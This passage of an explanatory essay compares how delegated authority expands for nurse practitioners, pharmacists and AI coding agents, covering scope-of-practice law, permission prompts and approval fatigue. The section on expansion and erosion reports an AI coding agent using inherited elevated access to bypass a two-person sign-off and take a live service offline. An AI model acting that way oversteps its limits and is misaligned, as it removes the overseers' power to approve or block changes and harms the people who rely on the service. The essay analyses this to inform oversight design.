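# How Delegated Authority Gradually Expands: Nurse Practitioners, Pharmacists, Paralegals and AI Agents

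## What is delegated authority, and in what ways can it widen?

Delegated authority is power to act that one party receives from another party that could act itself. For example, a physician may sign a standing order, a set of written instructions that lets nurses give a certain treatment to any patient who meets the stated conditions. When a patient who meets those conditions runs low on tablets, a nurse can send the refill to the pharmacy without calling the physician. A programmer also delegates authority when asking a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) to fix a bug. Before running the project's tests, the agent shows the programmer the command and waits for them to click "approve".

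Grants like the nurse's have grown over decades. Nurse practitioners, pharmacists and paralegals first did tasks under another profession's authority, and many later came to do those tasks on their own. Grants like the programmer's are only a few years old, and we don't yet know whether they are growing for the same reasons.

Both grants start out narrow. The Minnesota Board of Nursing advises that such a protocol should identify the patients it covers, the prescriber who signed it, the drug and dose, the contraindications, and the circumstances in which a prescription may be filled or refilled. It cannot cover controlled drugs. Without a protocol, a nurse who lacks advanced credentials must consult the prescriber before refilling a prescription, because guidance from the State of Minnesota (2010) treats renewing a prescription as originating one. The limits vary by state. A Massachusetts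 ruling, *Accepting, Verifying, Transcribing and Implementing Prescriber Orders* (2020), does not allow a standing order to authorise a nurse to extend an expired prescription.

The programmer's click also grants limited authority. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a permission prompt (a request for a person's approval before a particular action) for the test command "npm test". The user can approve the command once, reject it, or approve it and choose not to be asked again about commands that begin the same way. The last option saves an allow rule, a stored setting that approves a whole class of actions in advance. Some prompts also let the user switch to auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

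### Licence, scope and permission

A nurse practitioner's authority has two layers. The lower one is a licence, a state's permission to practise an occupation that the law closes to everyone without one. The licence comes with a scope of practice: the tasks the holder may lawfully perform, and the supervision under which they may do so. The National Governors Association's *Scope of Practice* (2022) similarly defines the rules by the activities and conditions they allow. Supervision means that another professional has to be involved, for instance by reviewing charts or working on the same site. Some states call this collaboration, but McMichael and Markowitz (2020) argue in *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* that the label matters little, because under either one a nurse practitioner cannot treat patients without a physician's involvement.

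A standing order is a layer of authority above a nurse's legal scope of practice, and it can authorise only acts within that scope. *Standing Orders for Nursing Practice in the Local Health Department Clinical Setting* (Little, 2022), a memo to North Carolina's health departments, explains that a nurse who phones in a prescription under a standing order acts as the prescriber's agent and is not practising medicine. The order must not leave the nurse to choose between treatments. An employer may restrict what a nurse does but may never expand it beyond the legal scope.

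Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an AI agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy, and acts toward goals its user has specified. To act, it needs tools, such as the ability to run code, send messages or change records. A permission lets the agent take one action or a class of actions. A coding agent's authority consists entirely of its permissions and the accounts and passwords it works through.

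Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating a task also assigns authority and responsibility, and so settles who is accountable for the outcome. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what the classical models of delegation specify: who can delegate, what they can delegate, how far down a chain the power can pass, how to revoke it, and whether the giver grants authority or transfers it. The physician with the standing order grants it, since she can still prescribe and can withdraw the order at any time. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with an advanced degree who examines patients, makes diagnoses and prescribes. In a state with full practice authority, the law requires no physician's supervision or agreement. Her power to prescribe there comes from her own licence and no physician can take it back, so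 authority that has widened this far is no longer delegated.

### Four ways of widening

Idaho widened its pharmacists' authority in all of these ways within a decade. *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (Adams, 2020) describes the changes from inside the state's Board of Pharmacy.

The simplest way to widen delegated authority is to add tasks. Idaho's legislature let pharmacists prescribe opioid antagonists (drugs that reverse an overdose) in 2015, adrenaline injectors in 2016 and all stop-smoking drugs in 2017. Each addition was small and had its own public-health argument. AI agents gain tasks in a similar way. Microsoft described a pattern in July 2026 in which a team gives an agent permission to read data, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and adds permission to write.

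Authority also widens when someone can do the same task with less supervision. Before 2011, an Idaho pharmacist could prescribe a vaccine only under a collaborative practice agreement, a written agreement in which a physician or other prescriber lets a pharmacist perform named clinical tasks. A 2011 law dropped that requirement for patients aged 12 and over. The programmer who answers "don't ask again" makes the same kind of change, because the same test command now runs without anyone checking it first.

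A grant of authority can widen to cover more people or more settings. In 2016 Idaho lowered the minimum age for pharmacist-prescribed vaccines from 12 to six. When a user saves an allow rule from a Claude Code permission prompt, the rule also covers later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A team can also put its permission settings under version control, so that they apply to every developer in the organisation.

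Authority can also widen when the power to decide what is allowed changes hands. By 2017 Idaho's legislators had tired of passing a separate bill for each class of drug, so they gave the Board of Pharmacy power to add drugs itself, within set conditions. The board added more than twenty categories. In 2019 the legislature removed the need for a board rule, and pharmacists now judge for themselves whether a case fits the general framework. The closest equivalent for AI agents is auto mode, in which the judgement about each action passes from the user to a classifier.

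This last kind of change probably matters most in the long run, because it determines how hard every later change is to make. Adding one drug used to take an act of the legislature. After 2017 it took a rule, and after 2019 it took a pharmacist's judgement. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on agents that change after their user has approved them, accepts gradually giving an agent more freedom within a limit the user has set, but objects to letting a record of good performance raise the limit itself. According to Adams, a good record did help to raise the limit in Idaho, but legislators made that change by a vote.

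### Formal and real authority

So far "authority" has meant what the rules allow, but the person with formal authority may not be the one actually in control. For example, a physician who must sign off a nurse practitioner's charts might sign forty of them on a Friday evening without opening one. The physician has supervised forty decisions on paper, but the nurse practitioner actually made all of them, and the signatures look the same as they would after a careful reading.

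Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior (the "principal") has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks into the options and recommends one. If the superior has investigated the options herself, she picks the project she likes best. If she has not, and their interests are not too far apart, her best choice given what she knows is to approve his recommendation, because a project she chose uninformed might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, and he has more of it the more often he is informed when she is not. The superior keeps formal authority because she can still overrule him at any time.

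The evidence on how often health care supervisors approve work they haven't read is patchy, but it suggests that this is common. The trade journal JUCM reported a survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina, where the law requires a physician's supervision. Of those who answered, 34.8% had never had their supervising physician at the same site in the previous six months. Physicians can supervise by telephone, however, so their absence doesn't prove that they weren't supervising. The amount of supervision also doesn't always match a nurse practitioner's experience. *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that more experienced nurse practitioners generally had less oversight, but some with no experience had none and some with over twenty years had a great deal. McMichael and Markowitz say in a footnote that no systematic evidence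 shows providers complying with the detailed rules on chart review and on-site supervision.

In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) observed five Finnish physicians handling renewal requests and held group discussions with seven others. The physicians described how, with many requests and little time, renewing a prescription had turned from a treatment decision into a technical task. Their account closely fits the model, because they always had the right to refuse a renewal but had too little time to judge whether they should. A study of twelve physicians in one municipality cannot show how widespread this is.

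Decisions can also improve when the delegate holds real authority. A clinician quoted in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* was glad to have passed refill requests to a team of nurse practitioners, because they looked back through the record, whereas a busy doctor might just sign to clear the inbox.

Users of coding agents report similar habits to the Finnish physicians. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because respondents were describing their own diligence, the true figures are likely worse.

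### Expansion and erosion

Expansion is any widening of authority. Erosion is expansion that nobody entitled to grant it knowingly decided on. Idaho's legislature expanded authority without erosion when it voted to let pharmacists prescribe stop-smoking drugs, because members had heard testimony on that question. If a programmer approves a command without reading it, and the command accesses files the programmer would have kept closed, the expansion is erosion because the programmer never knowingly decided to allow that access.

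Wider authority counts as erosion unless someone grants it knowingly and has the right to do so. A programmer who reads "don't ask again for npm test" and accepts it has knowingly given the agent a little more authority, so this is not erosion. A clinic manager in North Carolina who tells nurses to go beyond their legal scope also acts knowingly, but this is erosion because the manager has no right to grant that authority.

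A related idea is function creep, which Koops (2021) defines in *The concept of function creep* as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Delegated authority can also widen imperceptibly. In Microsoft's example of the agent that began with permission to read, the agent's job grows and the team grants it broader permission than intended, without rethinking its role or considering the authority that results.

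Limits on delegated authority can erode without anyone deciding to loosen them. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented failures of AI agents into twelve types. They classed 44 as "overextension of delegated authority," in which authority granted for one purpose gradually extends to others. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, kept returning content from code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners had granted nothing new, but the old access continued after the reason for it had ended. In another case, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. The agent used that access to bypass the two-person sign-off that changes to live systems normally require, and took a service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The engineer could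 lend the agent access, but nobody had decided to waive the second colleague's approval.

Whether authority widens by a vote or by erosion matters even if the nurse, pharmacist or agent ends up able to do the same things. One reason is accountability. A vote has authors, a date and usually a record of the arguments, so a later legislature can ask whether the reasons still hold, whereas with erosion there is nobody to ask. The other reason is that erosion makes the evidence for the next step unreliable. In a log, a hundred unread approvals look like a hundred endorsements, and anyone who uses the log to decide whether the agent has earned more freedom will count them that way. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

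### A question that evidence can answer

Comparing the professions with AI agents raises three testable questions: which causes widened professional authority, whether those causes are present for agents, and what difference review made. A cause is credible if it was present before authority widened and was weak or absent where authority did not widen. Paralegals, whose authority has widened less, are therefore as informative as pharmacists. For agents, evidence of a cause has to come from usage data or experiments, because a resemblance to nursing does not prove that the same cause is present. Review made a difference only if it changed, delayed or blocked a proposal.

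Any such comparison has a selection problem, because researchers have paid more attention to professions that gained authority than to those that did not. McMichael and Markowitz list twenty-two recent studies of nurse practitioner laws, all of which compare changes in outcomes in states that changed their law with changes elsewhere. That design is sound, but it can't be used to study an occupation that never got a bill to a vote. The problem also comes partly from who writes the accounts. Adams worked for the board whose rules he describes, and his report that no patient safety concerns had reached the board covers only about two years. A shortage, a good record and allies outside the profession stand out as causes in the successful cases, but they may have been just as present in failures that nobody wrote up.

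The evidence on AI agents has the opposite bias, because Wang and colleagues drew their cases from two public repositories of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. Taking both literatures at face value would therefore mean comparing the professions' successes with the agents' accidents. The 44 cases show that delegated authority can outgrow its purpose, and some of the ways this happens. They cannot show how often it happens, because neither repository records the times an agent used an old permission in a new setting and nothing went wrong.

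## How did nurse practitioners move from delegated tasks to independent practice?

Nurse practitioners in the United States have gained independence one state at a time, and after six decades many states still require a physician's involvement. The role began in 1965 at the University of Colorado, where Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started a programme that taught registered nurses to examine children, look after healthy ones and treat common illnesses. Graduates worked alongside physicians, and no state's law yet described their job.

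This was a legal problem, because states reserved diagnosis and treatment for physicians. In 1971 Idaho became the first state to recognise both as part of specially trained nurses' work. A nurse could perform only the acts that the state's boards of medicine and nursing had jointly authorised, so physicians still had a say in every addition. Idaho did not grant full practice authority until July 2004, according to dates McMichael and Markowitz compiled from state laws. Colorado did so in July 2010, 45 years after Ford and Silver's programme opened.

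Walsh University's history of the profession lists five states with full practice authority by 1994: Alaska, Iowa, Montana, New Mexico and Oregon. McMichael and Markowitz's table begins in 1998, with eight states and the District of Columbia. Only Arizona, Idaho and Washington joined them by the end of 2008. The Institute of Medicine urged states to lift their restrictions at the start of the 2010s, and sixteen more states granted full practice authority during that decade.

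The table begins in 1998 because in 1997 Congress changed how Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid for nurse practitioners' work. Before that, McMichael and Markowitz explain, Medicare paid for this work only as part of a physician's service, and many private insurers did the same. So even nurse practitioners whom the state allowed to work alone needed a physician to earn a living.

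### What each kind of law requires of a physician

States have reduced the physician's role in stages, though few went through every stage and some have stopped partway. The most restrictive arrangement is delegation, in which the physician holds the authority and allows the nurse practitioner to use it. In Michigan, nurse practitioners still need a physician's delegation to prescribe controlled drugs, which the government restricts because people may abuse them. Since April 2017 they have been able to prescribe other drugs without delegation.

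A protocol removes the need to delegate each task separately. Missouri's supreme court accepted nurses' work under such protocols in *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983). In Alabama, the boards of nursing and medicine must both approve the protocol and the formulary, the list of drugs that the nurse practitioner may prescribe. The *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the collaborating physician there must also be on site for at least 10% of the nurse practitioner's working hours if the nurse practitioner has less than two years' collaborative experience.

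The lists of drugs that nurse practitioners could prescribe grew in steps, separately from changes to the rest of their job. Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule II holds the most tightly restricted drugs that anyone may prescribe. Before August 2001, nurse practitioners in Washington State could independently prescribe only uncontrolled drugs and those in Schedule V, the least restricted schedule. The state then added Schedules II to IV, on condition that the nurse practitioner had a written agreement with a physician about when to consult. In January 2006, it dropped that requirement.

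Under a written collaboration agreement, the physician has continuing duties but does not direct the daily work. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 2996* (2026) describes the state's version, called a joint protocol. The physician must be present or reachable electronically, review patients' charts periodically, and review and sign the protocol every year. The protocol must state whether the nurse has to consult the physician before prescribing a controlled drug. The physician's name, address and telephone number appear on every prescription.

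An agreement like this also gives physicians a veto over whether a nurse practitioner can work at all, since she must find a physician willing to sign. Maryland removed that veto in October 2010. A nurse practitioner there still had to file a form naming a physician she would collaborate with, but the physician didn't have to sign it. The state abolished the form five years later. In 2015, New York stopped requiring a written agreement for nurse practitioners with 3,600 hours of practice, although they still had to keep up a "collaborative relationship" with a physician or a hospital. A law signed in April 2022 removed that duty too, as JD Supra reported.

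New York's 3,600 hours are a transition-to-practice period, meaning supervised work that a practitioner must complete before working independently. Such a period makes the physician's role temporary instead of permanent. The periods that Phillips lists differ widely. Colorado requires 750 hours of mentored prescribing, a little over four months of full-time work, while Arkansas requires 6,240 hours of practice with a physician, about three years. The range is so wide that the numbers look more like the results of separate negotiations than of evidence about when nurse practitioners can safely work alone.

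Even a temporary requirement for physician supervision can keep a nurse practitioner from working. Nursing boards and nursing organisations in nine states told Phillips of significant barriers, including a lack of physicians in rural areas and high supervision fees. These groups have an interest in the matter, but the rural problem is easy to understand, because a state that loosens its rules for lack of physicians may still require every new nurse practitioner to find one as a supervisor.

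Full practice authority removes a nurse practitioner's remaining legal tie to a physician. She answers to the licensing board and is responsible for her own decisions, including when to refer a patient to a physician. Some states, such as Alaska and Arizona, grant this authority without a transition period.

### Why the counts of states disagree

The number of states with full practice authority depends on how it is defined. McMichael and Markowitz count a state if it does not require supervision or collaboration and does not restrict nurse practitioners' power to prescribe, even if it has a transition period. By that definition, they found 32 by the end of 2022, including the District of Columbia.

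The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) uses a stricter test. Its *State Practice Environment* defines a full practice state as one that lets all nurse practitioners evaluate patients, diagnose, order tests, treat and prescribe under the exclusive authority of the board of nursing. A reduced practice state either requires a career-long collaboration agreement or limits where nurse practitioners can do some of their work. A restricted practice state requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management.

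The two systems classify several states differently. McMichael and Markowitz date Virginia's full practice authority to April 2018, whereas the association classifies the state as restricted. Experienced nurse practitioners in Virginia can work without a physician, but the boards of nursing and medicine regulate nurse practitioners jointly, which does not meet the association's standard for full practice. McMichael and Markowitz's table also lists Arkansas and West Virginia as having full practice authority, while the association's map labels them "reduced practice."

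Earlier researchers disagreed even more. Some looked only at whether nurse practitioners could practise without a physician, some only at whether they could prescribe, and others combined the two. One group asked a panel of experts to rate each state on a mixture of major and minor rules, which made it hard to tell which rule had produced a result. Many took their dates from the annual legislative update that Phillips now writes. Its early editions gave the date a law was enacted, which can be well before it takes effect, and the update missed some changes made by regulation. Some researchers tried to correct for the delay by moving every date a year or more later, but the delay differs from law to law.

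These errors in dates lead researchers to count years of supervised practice as independent practice, or the reverse. McMichael and Markowitz therefore had law students trace each statute and regulation through legal databases, had a second group check the work, and then reviewed it themselves.

Their method still requires judgement. They date New York's full practice authority to January 2015, when the collaborative relationship was still compulsory, partly because nurse practitioners there understood the law as giving them full authority. DailyNurse dates it to April 2022. A researcher studying New York in 2018 could therefore classify it as having full practice authority or not. The table includes Florida from July 2020, although its law covers only primary care.

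*Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) reported that the association counted 27 states and the District of Columbia as having full practice authority in July 2026. Wisconsin's new law took effect that September and would bring the total to 28. Other counts differ. The Wisconsin Nurses Association called the state the 29th when the governor signed the law in 2025, and an insurer's guide, CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026), gives "approximately 30" for some form of full authority. The association's figure is the best one to use for now because it applies a published definition. However, it leaves out states such as Virginia, where experienced nurse practitioners can work without a physician, so it understates how many can do so nationally.

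### California's two classes of nurse practitioner

In 2020, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 890 (AB 890), a single law that expanded nurse practitioners' authority in several steps. Until then, every nurse practitioner in the state had worked under "standardized procedures", written documents that set out what they could do beyond ordinary nursing and who would supervise them. The law created two classes of nurse practitioner with more freedom, each named after the section of the code that defines it.

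A nurse practitioner starts with a transition period of three years or 4,600 hours. She still works under standardized procedures during this time, but either a physician or another nurse practitioner can supervise her. She can then apply to become a "103 NP", a category that opened in 2023. A 103 NP can practise and prescribe without standardized procedures or physician supervision, but only in certain group settings where she has colleagues, such as a clinic or a medical group.

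A nurse practitioner in the second class, the "104 NP", can practise outside those settings and so can open her own office. She must first work another three years or 4,600 hours as a 103 NP in good standing, according to *Expanding APRN Authority*, a guide by the law firm Quarles. The state began accepting applications on 1 January 2026, because nobody could have met this requirement sooner. A new graduate therefore needs at least six years or 9,200 hours to become a 104 NP. Even then, she may work only within her education, training and national certification.

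| Stage | Experience needed | Earliest date | What the nurse practitioner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition period | None beyond qualification | Already in place when the classes opened | Practise under standardized procedures and supervision |
| 103 NP | 3 years or 4,600 hours in transition | 2023 | Practise without them in certain group settings |
| 104 NP | A further 3 years or 4,600 hours as a 103 NP | January 2026 | Practise independently in any setting |

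AB 890 widened authority in two of the ways that Idaho used with its pharmacists. The first certificate removes supervision, and the second adds settings. The law also let nurse practitioners supervise newer nurse practitioners, a role physicians had controlled. In 2020 the final step was more than five years away, which could have reassured its opponents, but it didn't require another vote by the legislature. The AANP still classes California as a restricted state, its least permissive category, even though a nurse practitioner there can now have her own independent office.

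### The Veterans Affairs rule

The federal government leaves most scope-of-practice law to the states, but it can set the rules in its own hospitals. In December 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest health care system, gave full practice authority to the nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and clinical nurse specialists (nurses with advanced training in one area of care) it employed. The rule overrode state laws that required a physician's oversight. A nurse practitioner at a veterans' hospital in Texas could now treat patients there without supervision, but if she also worked at a private clinic, Texas law still required a physician's involvement there.

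The department left out nurse anaesthetists, the fourth kind of advanced practice registered nurse (APRN). Its original proposal had included them, and anaesthesiologists had campaigned against that part. The department explained that it had no broad shortage of anaesthesia care. It also kept the federal limits on controlled drugs.

The department's explanation made authority depend on need. If the department had been judging competence alone, the supply of anaesthesiologists would have been irrelevant. Some states have decided differently. Wisconsin's new law covers nurse anaesthetists, and New Mexico authorised their independent practice in 2025.

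### What became of the COVID-19 waivers

In 2020 governors suspended many supervision rules so that hospitals and clinics could use their staff more freely. These waivers were temporary, usually lasting until the emergency ended, and each state then had to decide whether to restore the old rule. McMichael and Markowitz leave the waivers out of their table because they were temporary.

New Jersey made part of its waiver permanent and let the rest lapse. Its governor waived the joint protocol in 2020, and the waiver lasted six years. As the waiver neared its end in February 2026, a new governor extended the emergency by 45 days "to avoid an abrupt end" (State of New Jersey, 2026). On 30 March she signed a law to replace the waiver. Nurse practitioners with more than 5,000 hours of advanced practice can continue without a protocol if they provide primary or behavioural health care. The law excludes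 general obstetrics and cosmetic services.

Nurses who would not reach 5,000 hours within a year could continue working without a collaborating physician for six months, after which they needed one again. But the law let them count the hours they had worked without a protocol, so work done under an emergency exception counted toward permanent independence.

The waiver also produced evidence for the law. The New Jersey Legislature stated in the bill that over 45% of the state's advanced practice nurses had reported working without the restrictions, and that there were no reports of adverse incidents involving them. Over six years, someone would probably have noticed a serious rise in harm. But the bill did not compare these nurses' patients with anyone else's, and a missed diagnosis doesn't always lead to a report, so the lack of reports can't show that care was equally good.

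Physician assistants in New York, who also diagnose and treat patients but whose profession developed under physicians' supervision, had less success. In 2026 the governor proposed making their wider pandemic authority permanent, with independence after more than 8,000 hours in a specialty. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported that the proposal failed and named physician groups' opposition as a likely factor. Those groups argued that physician assistants, unlike nurse practitioners, had always worked in teams led by physicians. Both professions had worked under looser rules during the pandemic, so emergency experience alone does not explain which changes lasted.

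New York's 2022 law letting experienced nurse practitioners practice independently had an expiry date, which the legislature moved in 2024. The AANP and the governor both asked for a permanent law in 2026, but the state instead moved the date again, from July 2026 to July 2030, according to Dermatology Times' *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (2026). If the legislature does nothing before then, these nurse practitioners will have to find collaborating physicians again.

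### The medical associations' campaign

Physicians' associations have opposed these changes throughout. Their main argument is that physicians complete four years of medical school and at least three years of residency, which is far more clinical training than a nurse practitioner's degree requires. They say a physician should lead the team because the hard part of primary care is noticing the rare serious illness among many ordinary complaints. They also worry that patients may mistake a nurse with a doctorate for a physician.

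The nurses reply that their training should be judged against the work they do. AANP's *Issues at a Glance* points out that every nurse practitioner must graduate from a nationally accredited programme and pass a national board examination. The nurses add that supervision often amounts to paperwork, for which a physician may charge a fee. McMichael and Markowitz argue that a compulsory tie to physicians weakens nurse practitioners' ability to compete with them. The Federal Trade Commission has raised the same concern. Physicians' conflict of interest isn't enough to dismiss their argument about training, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from patients' outcomes.

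Wisconsin is one state where physicians' groups have campaigned successfully against independent practice. A 2022 bill would have ended required collaboration for most advanced practice nurses after 3,840 hours in their role, and immediately for nurse-midwives. The state medical society asked physicians to write to the governor, and the American Medical Association spread the appeal through its Scope of Practice Partnership. They argued, among other things, that Wisconsin already had some of the best health care in the country. The governor vetoed the bill, and vetoed another version in 2024.

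He signed a third version in August 2025. Reynolds (2026), in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*, describes the changes. A nurse now needs 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist available for consultation, and each stage must last at least 24 months. Most nurses who treat pain with invasive techniques must still work with a pain physician unless they practise in a hospital. The law also bars nurses from using titles that could make patients think they are physicians. After these changes, the medical society moved from opposition to neutrality. Its policy advocate told lawmakers that they had "listened to the concerns that physician groups brought forward".

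The associations therefore lost the main question in Wisconsin but delayed the change by three years and shaped its terms. They did something similar in New Jersey. The 2026 bill originally covered all advanced practice nurses and would have let nurse anaesthetists work without supervision after 24 months or 2,400 hours. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026) credits its state affiliate with getting anaesthesia removed. As a lobbying group, the society has an interest in claiming credit, but the final law does leave anaesthesia out.

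Bills have failed elsewhere too. One failed in Mississippi in April 2025, and Oklahoma's governor vetoed one in 2024, saying nurse practitioners should stay under physicians' supervision. CM&F Group reports that Oklahoma's legislature passed a new bill in 2025 and overrode the governor's veto. Nurse practitioners there can now prescribe independently, except for Schedule II drugs, after 6,240 hours under a physician's supervision.

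These cases suggest that the nurses' victories tend to last longer than their defeats. Supporters can reintroduce a failed bill each session, and opponents have to stop it every time. Once a law passes, thousands of practitioners and their patients rely on it, which makes repeal harder. New York is an exception because the nurses there must keep winning. This sample also omits bills that died quietly in committee.

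Nurses have also argued that restrictive states lose staff. Farhat (2026), in *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training*, reported on nurses who crossed state lines to escape the rules, and New Jersey's legislature cited such departures in its bill. The research is mixed. Two studies listed by McMichael and Markowitz found that nurse practitioners were less likely to leave states that gave them wider authority, but a third found that the laws had no effect on moves between states.

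States now also have a financial reason to grant nurse practitioners full practice authority. AONL's *Rural Health Transformation program may lead to more full-practice authority states* cites the AANP's president, who said that states could get more money from a $50 billion federal rural health programme if they did so.

### Small changes, and the ties that remain

Most legal changes are much smaller than those that lead to a veto. Phillips counted 23 states that changed their rules for advanced practice nurses in 2025. Arkansas let them authorise diabetic shoes. Nevada passed a law on physical examinations for firefighters, and Ohio gave nurse practitioners a general power to sign forms that had required a physician's signature. Georgia allowed them to prescribe an emergency five-day supply of certain opioids. Few people would campaign against changes this small, but each one removes a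 situation in which a nurse practitioner needs a physician.

Nurse practitioners with full practice authority may still need an arrangement with a physician. Medicare pays for a nurse practitioner's services only if she works in collaboration with a physician. Reynolds reports that lawyers in Wisconsin don't yet know whether a nurse practitioner who drops her agreement under the new law will meet that condition. One firm advised practices to revise their agreements instead of ending them. Employers can also still require an agreement as a condition of the job. In most states, insurers pay nurse practitioners 75% to 85% of a physician's rate for equivalent services.

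Arizona has had full practice authority since December 1999, and its rules let nurse practitioners admit patients to health care facilities and discharge them. But a separate health department regulation requires an attending physician for every patient in an acute care hospital. According to Phillips, hospitals cite that regulation when they refuse to let nurse practitioners admit patients on their own.

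## How did pharmacists gain the power to prescribe?

In 1979 Washington State widened its legal definition of pharmacy to include "initiating or modifying" drug therapy, as long as the pharmacist followed written guidelines that a prescriber had approved. This was the first state law to let pharmacists prescribe, according to the Washington State Pharmacy Association's *Applicant Report for Expanded Prescribing by Pharmacists* (2024).

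In the early 1950s, the pharmacist's job was shrinking. A 1951 federal law stopped pharmacists from refilling prescriptions without a physician's authorisation, and the profession's 1952 code of ethics prohibited them from discussing a drug's effects with the patient. *Empowering Public Health Pharmacy Practice* (Cernasev, Aruru and colleagues, 2021) describes how this began to change in the Indian Health Service, which provides federal health care to Native Americans. Its pharmacists started helping to manage drug treatment in the 1960s, and in 1973 the Service developed the first collaborative practice agreement.

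At first, Washington's Board of Pharmacy had to approve each set of guidelines. Since 1981 the state's rules have instead specified what an agreement must contain: the diseases and drugs it covers, the decisions the pharmacist may make, the criteria to follow, and a plan for reporting back to the prescriber. Agreements now expire after two years, and prescribers cannot authorise anything outside their own current practice. By 2018 the state had more than 33,000 agreements on file, according to a formal legal opinion, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AGO 2020 No. 4* (2020). Pharmacists used these agreements to provide vaccines, birth control, antibiotics for urinary tract infections and treatment for insect stings.

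Pharmacists have to identify an insect sting before they can treat it, so the state's medical commission asked whether those working under these agreements were practising medicine without a licence. The attorney general answered that they were not, provided they followed the agreement's guidelines, even if this amounted to diagnosis. No rule required the physician to see the patient first. One of his reasons was that the legislature had amended the same section of law eleven times since 1982 without overriding the board's interpretation. The opinion took this as evidence that legislators accepted the meaning the board had given to the words they passed in 1979. This is close to erosion, although the sample agreements his office reviewed left pharmacists little discretion.

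The wording of these laws can make the change look smaller than it is. In 1995 the pharmacist William Zellmer advised his profession to avoid the word "prescribing". Washington first let pharmacists prescribe under their agreements in 1979, but didn't clarify in law that they "may prescribe" until 2013. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2013) records votes of 97–0 and 48–0, which suggests the word was no longer controversial there. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2068* (2026) still mostly uses the phrase "initiate therapy".

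### The four legal models

Pharmacists in the United States prescribe under four main legal models. The model that gives pharmacists the least independence is an agreement for a named patient. For example, a physician diagnoses someone with high blood pressure and then authorises a pharmacist to adjust that person's medicines. In Kansas, the physician must already have a relationship with the patient and remains responsible for directing and supervising the pharmacist.

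An agreement for a population covers anyone who meets its written criteria, so the physician doesn't have to refer each patient. *Exploring the Evolving Role of Pharmaceutical Services in Community Pharmacies* gives the example of treating influenza in patients with no signs that require automatic referral.

Under either kind of agreement, a pharmacist needs a willing prescriber, just as many nurse practitioners need a willing physician. Adams says this has made agreements less common in community pharmacies, partly because the two professions may compete for the same patients. The Washington State Pharmacy Association adds that 74% of physicians worked for hospitals, health systems or other companies by 2022, and that these large employers don't let them sign agreements with outside pharmacists. It says finding a prescriber to sign an agreement for vaccines often takes months. The association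 was applying for wider authority, so it had reason to stress the difficulty. Its own figures show that many pharmacists find a willing prescriber, since 59% of the 569 who answered a 2023 survey prescribed under an agreement or protocol.

Under a statewide protocol, pharmacists do not need a partner. A state agency publishes instructions for treating a condition, and any qualified pharmacist may follow but not change them. Kansas law has provided for protocols on influenza, strep throat and urinary tract infections since 2022. A committee decides which drugs each protocol covers, what training pharmacists need and when they must refer a patient to a physician. NACDS (2026), the chain drugstores' association, reported that Oregon's pharmacy board adopted new vaccine protocols in September 2026. Because the instructions are specific, the state has to revise them whenever clinical guidelines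 change.

Authority over a class of drugs gives pharmacists the most independence of the four models. The law names the class, such as drugs for quitting smoking, and the pharmacist decides whether to prescribe one, which one and at what dose, without a plan written in advance by a physician or agency.

States often use several models at once. *Through the Lens of Expanded Scope of Practice* describes pharmacists prescribing contraception under agreements in some states, under protocols in others, and on their own authority elsewhere. The same pharmacist may therefore need a physician's signature to prescribe for one patient but not for another.

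### Idaho's bills, one drug at a time

Idaho moved through these models over about twenty years, and Adams records who argued for each step.

| Year | What changed | Origin or main argument |
|---|---|---|
| By 1998 | Pharmacists could start and modify drug treatment under agreements, at first only for patients whom the prescriber had referred | The board and legislature later allowed agreements for populations as they grew comfortable with the model |
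| 2011 | Vaccines for people aged 12 and over, and fluoride supplements, without an agreement | The Board of Pharmacy's bill followed the 2009 influenza pandemic; a dentist championed fluoride |
| 2015 | Opioid antagonists | A legislator proposed the bill to prevent overdose deaths |
| 2016 | Epinephrine (adrenaline) injectors; minimum age for vaccines lowered to six | A food-allergy group proposed the epinephrine bill |
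| 2017 | Tuberculosis skin-test products and all tobacco-cessation drugs; then House Bill 191 | Supporters of the tobacco bill cited public health; legislators from both parties sponsored House Bill 191 |
| 2018 | More than 20 categories of drugs and devices | The board used its new power to make rules |
| 2019 | House Bill 182 ended the need for a rule for each drug | Legislators thought the board's general framework was strong enough |

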